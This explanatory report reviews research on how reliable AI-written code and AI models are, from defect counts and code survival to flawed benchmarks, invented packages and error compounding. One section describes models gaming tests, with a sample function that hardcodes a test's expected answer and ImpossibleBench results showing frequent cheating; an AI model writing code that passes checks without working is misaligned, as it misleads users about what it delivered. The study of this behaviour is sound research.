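The owner tries a file with the amounts 10, 20 and 30 and gets 60, then an empty file and gets 0. Both answers are right. A month later, the till records a large sale as "1,250.00". Python can't convert text with a comma into a number, so the function returns 0 for the whole day, as if there had been no sales. It does the same if a software update moves the files to another folder, or if the computer is too busy to open another file.

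The function would be safer without its error handling. It would still pass both tests, because the sum of an empty file is already zero, but it would stop at the amount with the comma and show that amount in an error message. A third test with a badly formatted amount would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of writing it.

### Defects in 302,600 AI-written changes

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that broad exception handling like this was the most common defect in AI-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study covered 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) whose records named one of five AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot or Claude. The commits came from 6,299 repositories (stores of project code) that each had at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

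Liu and colleagues then checked each changed file as it was before and after the commit, using automatic tools that look for known problems in code without running it. They counted a problem as new only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, with rates ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily make it wrong. Another 6.0% were correctness problems, and 4.7% were security problems. Broad exception handling made up 8.5% of the total. In one case, Claude Code added a few lines to the project ArchiveBox that loaded data from a file and ignored any errors. The project fixed this within hours.

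The 28,931 correctness problems were concentrated in only 1,650 commits, or about one in 183, which averaged more than 17 problems each. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often an AI-written change breaks something. One in 183 isn't the true rate of faulty commits either, because a checker can detect a variable that the program never defines but not a wrong formula. It would probably flag the sales function for its broad exception handling, but not for the fact that a comma in the data would erase a day's sales.

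The researchers checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still there. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers steadily worked through old problems, a smaller share of the older ones should remain, so developers seem to fix most problems soon or not at all. However, the older commits also came from different models and projects, and the researchers counted a problem as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the whole file.

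Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about one in seven of the reported problems were not real. A larger limitation is that the study has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues explain that developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so it is hard to collect commits that people certainly wrote alone. The AI-written commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The study therefore shows what kinds of defects AI-written code contains and that many persist, but it can't show that people would have done better.

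### Does AI-written code last as long as human code?

Other researchers have compared AI-written and human code by measuring how long each line survives before somebody changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that their results conflict. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people lasted longer than those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code, but that at any given moment a line from an agent was about 1.5 times as likely to need a bug fix.

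Rahman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed partly because they measured differently. They took 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging) and analysed them in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count a change in spacing as a modification.

Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of method affected the size of this difference but almost never its direction. The results for Devin, which works more independently, depended heavily on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project tend to change together, as when a developer renames something throughout it.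 When the researchers accounted for this, only three analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner, no more than chance would produce. Comparing Devin's code only with human code in the same repository removed the difference entirely.

The finding about extra bug fixes is also uncertain. Some studies count a commit as a bug fix if its description contains words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues found that these keyword rules agreed poorly with people who had read the commits, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result depended on which method they used.

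How long code survives is also an indirect measure of its quality. A line may last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed what it does wrong. The sales function could remain unchanged for years while repeatedly losing a day's takings.

### When agents maintain the same code for months

A more direct way to look for fragile code is to keep changing it and see what breaks. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks from 68 real repositories. Each task starts with an old version of a project and aims for a newer one, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent examines the tests that the old version fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

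After each round, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the two versions the agents have closed. If the old version passes 50 tests, the later one passes 100 and the agents' code passes 80, they have closed 0.6 of the gap. The main score, EvoScore, is an average of these results in which later rounds can count for more. With a₁ as the result of the first round and N rounds in total,

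EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γ^N·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γ^N)

Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Both average 0.6 when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 the second pair's score rises to 0.77 while the first pair's stays at 0.6. Raising γ therefore favours agents whose code is still improving in the later rounds. When the researchers raised γ, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek dropped in the ranking, while Alibaba's Qwen models rose.

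Nearly all of the 20 models caused regressions, meaning that their changes made the code fail tests it used to pass. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models did so for more than half. The rules made regressions more likely, though, because the agent that wrote the code could not run any tests. Agents in ordinary use usually can, and would catch some of these mistakes. There is also no human regression figure for comparison. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same company.

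SWE-CI compares the style of the models' finished code with that of code by human developers. On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as rules about names and line length, better than the developers did. But all 20 did worse on an index of maintainability that penalises complicated logic. The models also changed fewer lines. The researchers conclude that people, unlike the models, use the extra lines to make code easier to extend.

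That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the index is a formula applied to the text of a program, and a worse score doesn't prove that the next change will be harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and asked agents to make the second and third changes twice, starting once from code that included the human developers' earlier changes and once from code that included the agent's own.

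Agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14 points when the code also had to pass all the tests from earlier changes. Most of that gap came from existing bugs. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier code already failed some of the earlier tests, and the updated code almost never passed them all.

In one example, Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, made a first change that split some input into lines incorrectly. It succeeded at the second task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

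The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task. Agents then did about as well on their own code as on the developers', or slightly better. So Pan and colleagues conclude that AI-written code causes trouble for later agents mainly because it contains uncorrected errors, not because it is badly organised.

This is the most careful comparison with human code, because it changes only the starting code and keeps the task, agent and tests the same. But three changes to a small project (half had fewer than about 1,750 lines) may be too few for poor organisation to matter. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which the structure of agents' code deteriorated faster than that of people's code over long tasks. The agents in Pan's experiment also never saw the tests they were failing. The researchers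 advise agents to make sure that all earlier tests still pass, but this helps only if somebody has written tests that catch the mistakes.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often a human maintainer would accept AI-written code that had passed its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

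METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know who wrote each patch, and could accept it or ask for changes. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a rejection partly reflects taste or changing standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

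Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some rejected patches were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. Only the latter are clearly fragile or faulty, so the rejection rate overstates how often the code would have failed in use.

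The models also had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

Tests also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models most often failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark.

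METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a good patch. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected any of these particular patches. Both results can be true, because a flawed test may have rejected only bad patches in METR's sample.

OpenAI explained in a later audit how such tests come about. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The tests may then require details that the problem report never mentions. If the developers named their new function `parse_date` and the test calls it by that name, a model that wrote an equally good function called `read_date` would fail. To avoid this, Pan and colleagues had two language models and two people check that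 the instructions stated everything the tests required.

### How a reward for passing tests can encourage fragile code

Reinforcement learning often rewards code that passes tests like these, so models learn to write code that passes tests but doesn't necessarily work.

Broad exception handling may be an example. Suppose a training task tests a function on strange input that the model doesn't know how to handle. If the function stops with an error, it fails those tests unless they expect an error. If it catches the error and returns zero, it passes when zero is the expected answer or when the test checks only that the program keeps running. Returning zero does worse than stopping only when a test expects an error. If such tests are rare, training would gradually make this kind of error handling more common, even though nobody wanted it.

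This is a plausible explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not study why the assistants wrote such code. Models could also have picked up the habit from human programmers, who write code this way too. In a review of 114 studies, He and colleagues (2026) report growing evidence that defects in generated code come from flaws in the training data. They add that researchers still know little about how particular flaws lead to particular defects. A developer could separate the two causes by comparing a model's use of broad exception handling on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

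A model can also pass a test by writing code for that test alone. Suppose that the instructions ask for a function that averages a list, but a test wrongly says that the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 5. An honest function returns 4 and fails. This one passes:

```
def average(numbers):
    if numbers == [2, 4, 6]:
        return 5
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models exploit tests. It changes coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which means that every pass involves cheating. The leading models of the time frequently cheated, and stronger models generally did so more often.

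The result shows that many models will put passing the tests ahead of following the instructions when the two conflict. It doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists and is often easier to write. But the same behavior can occur even when the tests are correct. A model that can't find the real cause of a bug may still be able to make the failing test pass, and the user would see the same green tick either way. The relationship with ability suggests that better models may not solve this by themselves, since it takes some skill to work out what a test checks and satisfy only that.

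### What the model doesn't know about the system

A model can write a function that is correct by itself but wrong for the program around it. One example is the use of undefined names, by far the most common correctness problem in Liu and colleagues' study. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number in the code with a named constant, which is normally good practice, but never defined the constant. The program stopped with an error when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it after three weeks. In another project, Firecrawl, Devin passed on a setting called `cache` that didn't exist in that part of the code, and the bug lasted 42 days.

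A line of AI-written code can look right on its own but conflict with code elsewhere in the project. To notice the mistake, the model has to check the line against that other code, which it may not have read. An agent can search the project and run the program, but it has to decide to do so, and a large project contains more code than it can read for every change.

Developers seem to recognise that AI-written code can overlook a project's requirements. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), practitioners raised this problem slightly more often than code that is incorrect or made up. These are opinions, but experiments also suggest the problem is real. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* describes one in which researchers added rules about how a program should be organised, such as which parts may read the database. The share of tests that agents passed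 fell by an average of 27 percentage points. In another study it cites, giving a model a document about the program's design helped it follow that design, though such a document helps only if it is accurate.

Some of the missing knowledge isn't in the code. A repository rarely records how many people will use a program at once, how slow the network gets or what strange data customers will enter. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web search tool that requests a page without setting a time limit. The tool works when the server answers, but it can wait forever if the server never responds. Liu and colleagues found the line that makes this request still in place in the project's latest version.

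Security problems often follow the same pattern, because the code is safe with the input its author expected. In a Microsoft project, Copilot built a database command by inserting a table name supplied by the user. Tests that use only ordinary table names will pass, but an attacker could supply text that the database would treat as a separate command.

Human programmers make all of these mistakes too. But someone who has worked on a system for years may remember a past network failure, while a model can usually draw only on its training data, the files it reads and the user's request.

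### Invented packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes generate instructions to install packages that don't exist.

Spracklen and colleagues used 576,000 code samples to measure how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 recommended packages that do not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented, with 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

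*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same programming questions in April 2026 and checked the package names they suggested against the registries. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
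| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer does much worse than the others. But the best of the five only matches GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate in the earlier study at 3.59%. The best models therefore seem to have improved little, though the comparison is imperfect because several of the five are smaller or older models, neither Claude model used extended thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning.

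Models probably invent many package names because real ones tend to follow patterns. A name made of familiar parts can be a likely continuation of the text even if no package with that name exists.

An invented package is usually harmless, because the installation fails and the programmer notices at once. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code, an attack security researchers call *slopsquatting*. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

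Attackers seem to have made little use of invented package names so far. Churilov had accidentally left his list of these names public for six months, which let him test whether publication attracted attackers. About 1% of the names gained a real package in that time, whether or not they were on the list. However, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and somebody registered another with malware after the experiment.

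Churilov's study also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. An earlier version reported that all five models invented the same 127 package names. In 26 of those cases, the code was correct, because some Python packages are installed under one name and used in code under another. Pillow, for instance, appears in code as PIL. Checking the live registries as well as an old list of packages lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

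Looking up a package in the registry before installing it would catch a name that doesn't exist, but not one that an attacker has already registered. To catch the latter, a developer has to check who published the package and whether anyone else uses it.

### A company that doubled its output

If AI-written code were much more fragile than human code, a company that switched to it should soon have to undo and repair far more of its changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

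Output per engineer nearly doubled in the tenth month. Pull requests also grew larger, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Over the same period, the share of changes that the company later reversed and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat. These figures roughly compare AI-assisted code with human code, because the baseline is the company's own record from before most of its developers used AI.

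Even at a flat rate, total failures double when output doubles. If a company reverses 2% of its changes, it reverses 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000. Fragile code also takes time to fail. Output peaked in the last month of the study, so most of that month's bugs that need an unusual input or a later change to expose them would not have appeared yet.

The company may also have become less likely to notice problems. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automatic reviews overtook human ones, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He et al. describe this as the main cost of the switch. A reviewer with half as much time for each change is less likely to check what happens when the file contains a comma.

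The company was also unusual. It was enthusiastic about AI, paid for the tools without limits, and had many newer repositories. Most of the gain occurred in those repositories, and developers gained little in the older code. This may be because models perform worst where they have the least information about the system, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI-written code generally breaks soon after delivery. Two other studies are consistent with it. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI's help than code written without it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study of Java projects that found no change in the number of design flaws after the projects adopted agents. In these settings, people chose the tasks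 and reviewed at least some of the code, and the company could reverse a bad change. The agents in the SWE-CI and Pan experiments worked without that supervision, and their errors stayed in the code, where later changes built on them.

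## Do models become more reliable as they become more capable?

More capable models are usually more reliable, but reliability has improved more slowly than capability, and some aspects of reliability have hardly improved. The broadest study, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, found only a small overall gain in reliability over 24 months of model releases. Tests of easy questions suggest faster progress, partly because they measure something else.

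### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench tests customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

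Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, made some of the agents' tools fail, and changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then searched the run records for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

These tests produce scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

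### What the consistency score rewards

The main consistency measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)², the same measure that separated the imaginary Models A and B. For example, when p is 0.9, (2p − 1)² is 0.8², or 0.64. The table compares outcome consistency with pass^4.

| p | Outcome consistency | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

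When a model goes from failing a task every time to solving it half the time, its score on this consistency measure drops from 1 to 0, though any user would prefer the newer model. Models can therefore become less consistent by starting to solve harder tasks. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. But they noticed that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because those models kept failing them.

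With only five runs per task, the scores are also slightly too high. A model with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and luck often produces four successes or four failures. The low consistency the study found is therefore not a result of using too few runs.

The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, which removed most of the randomness from the answers. Agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

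### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Reliability may have improved less on GAIA because its agents work on the open web, where they can go wrong in many more ways than τ-bench's customer-service agents, which have a short list of permitted actions.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, but users can't tell from good calibration which answers to check. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures. Discrimination, the ability to separate the two, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Even on τ-bench, for most models, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than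 setting aside answers at random.

The newest models also committed far fewer safety violations. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rewording the instructions caused large drops for several models on GAIA. The researchers find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool sounds like a bigger problem than a new phrasing. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the rewording affects every task while few tool faults reach the agent. In the paper's outline of the code, a fault occurs on 20% of tool calls, but the software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. The results show that agents can handle an occasional error, but not how well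 they would handle tools that fail often.

The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each, and uses a language model to judge safety. The overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted its parts, and other weightings would be reasonable.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a perfect model wouldn't need this, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

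The formula for outcome consistency implies that high enough accuracy on a fixed set of questions guarantees consistency on them, but moderate accuracy doesn't. If a model's average accuracy is *a*, its consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. At 95%, it must be between 0.81 and 1, the scores of the imaginary Models A and B. At 99%, it is at least 0.96. Even then, the model may not do equally well on reworded questions or new kinds of input.

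Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), for the point that a highly capable system can be unreliable. That title would overstate the newer results. In the Princeton tests, larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, and only their consistency was often worse.

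### Evidence of faster progress

Google says that leading models made significant progress on Humanity's First Exam in six months. The way Google selected the questions probably exaggerates this progress, and its announcement gives no earlier scores. The length of task that models can complete, which METR calls their time horizon, has also grown quickly, but METR's headline figure requires only a 50% success rate.

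The exam and the Princeton study can both be right. The exam's main score rises whenever a model gets more answers right across repeated runs and rewordings. The Princeton score is meant to exclude accuracy, so a model can solve many more tasks without scoring higher. The exam's questions are also short and need no tools, whereas an agent on GAIA has many chances to make a mistake before it finishes. The exam doesn't measure whether a model can detect its own mistakes or how much damage they would do.

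The Princeton study and the exam also cover different models. The study's newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.5, while the exam's leaders include GPT-6.2 Astra, so the study can't rule out a recent jump in reliability.

### Why rare cases get little attention in training

As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pretraining minimises an average. For each piece of training text, the loss is a number that grows as the model gives the text a lower probability:

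loss = average of −log P(actual text)

A model can reach a very low average loss and still fail badly on rare cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up one in a million examples. If the model's probability for the right text in those cases rises from 1% to 99%, the average loss falls by about 0.000005. If its probability for the right text in all the other cases rises only from 50% to 50.5%, the average loss falls by about 0.01, roughly 2,000 times as much.

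In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), Aatish Bhatia shows how this can produce a basic failure. He trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each example as 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved, and a full stop once the puzzle was solved. An ordinary algorithm solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next token in those solutions.

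The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards. In 2,996 of them, it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. It hadn't memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and these were new.

Bhatia next gave the model a board one move from solved. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output a full stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence gave no sign of the errors.

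The reason is that shuffling almost never leaves a board nearly solved. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would contain about 0.3 such boards on average. Every training solution ended with the final move of the puzzle, so the training data had many examples of that move, but only at the end of a long list of moves and almost certainly never straight after the starting board.

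Testing the model on additional random boards would still have given a score of about 99.9%. Like Model B, this model has errors that stay hidden until somebody tries the right input. Adding nearly solved boards to the training data would probably fix these errors, but somebody first has to notice that such boards are missing.

The puzzle shows that a model can learn a hard task almost perfectly and still fail at an easy version of it, even when the training software has no faults and the data has no wrong answers. It can't explain why a particular chatbot recommends walking to the car wash, because commercial models learn from a far wider range of text, which includes plenty of easy questions.

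### Why code and mathematics improve fastest

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds to the unevenness, because it works only where answers can be checked automatically. Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, uses this to explain why people disagree about AI. Some have seen ChatGPT's free voice mode fail at silly questions. Others pay for the best coding agents and have seen one successfully reorganise a large program in an hour. He thinks both groups are accurately describing what they saw.

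His explanation is that a test suite can mark millions of attempts at a coding problem, while nothing comparable can mark an essay or business advice. In an earlier essay he wrote, "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation." The Decoder mentions rumours that OpenAI had a checker that would work in every field, but reports that nothing concrete had come of them.

The argument explains the rapid progress in code better than it explains small failures. Karpathy's two groups use different models at different prices, so the contrast between them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Many small failures also involve answers that a program could easily check, such as a count of the steaming mugs in a picture or advice on whether to drive. An automatic check makes this kind of training possible, but developers still have to create the tasks, and coding tasks are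 probably worth more to them than questions about mugs.

### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that some factual errors begin in pretraining. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it must have learned the date itself. By the paper's estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor predictor of text.

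Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best scores will tend to pick one that guesses.

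Their proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs nine points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

score = p − 9(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is above 0.9. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know". A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average. For any other confidence threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t).

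The arithmetic shows that the usual scoring favours guessing. Outsiders can't see how companies choose between versions of a model, so it is harder to know how much the scoring contributes to guessing in commercial products. The better calibration in the Princeton study suggests that developers can make progress despite the benchmarks. The argument has since appeared in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

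Greater capability can fix some errors, but it can't make every guess correct. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Reasoning can't, however, produce a birthday that the model never learned and can't look up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but that models can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. To be reliable on such questions, a model has to recognise what it doesn't know, which is the ability that hardly improved on GAIA.

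### Do errors become more random as models reason for longer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models' errors are mostly systematic or mostly random. They usually sampled each question at least 30 times, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They then split the error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers scatter around their average:

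error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability p. Its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over all 100 tasks, Model A scores 0.95 and Model B scores 0.

The random share of the error grew as models reasoned longer and took more actions, on both exam questions and coding tasks. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had more random errors than the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

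Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more systematic as models got larger, while errors on the hardest questions became more random, though this second trend was less clear. The result for easy questions fits Humanity's First Exam, where the best models' few mistakes fell into a small number of question families.

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong forum post by RobertM, points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the coding example, by contrast, a model that improves from passing a test 10% of the time to 90% becomes nine times as "incoherent". In the comments, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. Anthropic's blog post explains that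 the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

RobertM objects most to the paper's broader conclusion, that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Exam questions and coding tasks are weak evidence for that conclusion. He accepts that the paper could have honestly reported the result about longer tasks.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what that result shows about models. A question that takes a short argument to answer may have only one plausible wrong answer, while one that takes a long argument may have several. Errors would then vary more across longer attempts because of the questions, even if the models didn't lose track of their reasoning. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Under either one, long reasoning is a sign to users that another attempt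 might give a different answer.

As with Model A, combining several answers reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of the variance. The bias stayed the same. Averaging works when a user can ask a question again, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and average ten attempts.

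## How do small errors add up over a long task?

An error rate that hardly matters in a single answer can ruin a task with hundreds of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors on different steps are independent, and one error is enough to spoil the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = p^n

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time.

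| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step tenfold lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement can look tiny, such as a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

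### Do errors have to accumulate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this formula to argue that language models have a built-in limit. He treats every token as a step with some chance of taking the answer off course. If each token had a 99.9% chance of staying on course, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time, and much longer answers would almost always fail.

The usual reply is that a wrong token doesn't have to spoil the answer, because the model can notice the mistake and correct it. If a model repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

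P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. The repairs raise its chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired error from 37% to 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

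Correcting errors weakens LeCun's argument but doesn't refute it. If some errors go uncorrected, the chance of success still falls towards zero as the task gets longer. How quickly it falls depends on how many errors the model catches, which can't be worked out from the formula.

### What a time horizon measures

METR measures this decline on software tasks that take skilled people from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that these lengths are how long the tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

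To find the horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

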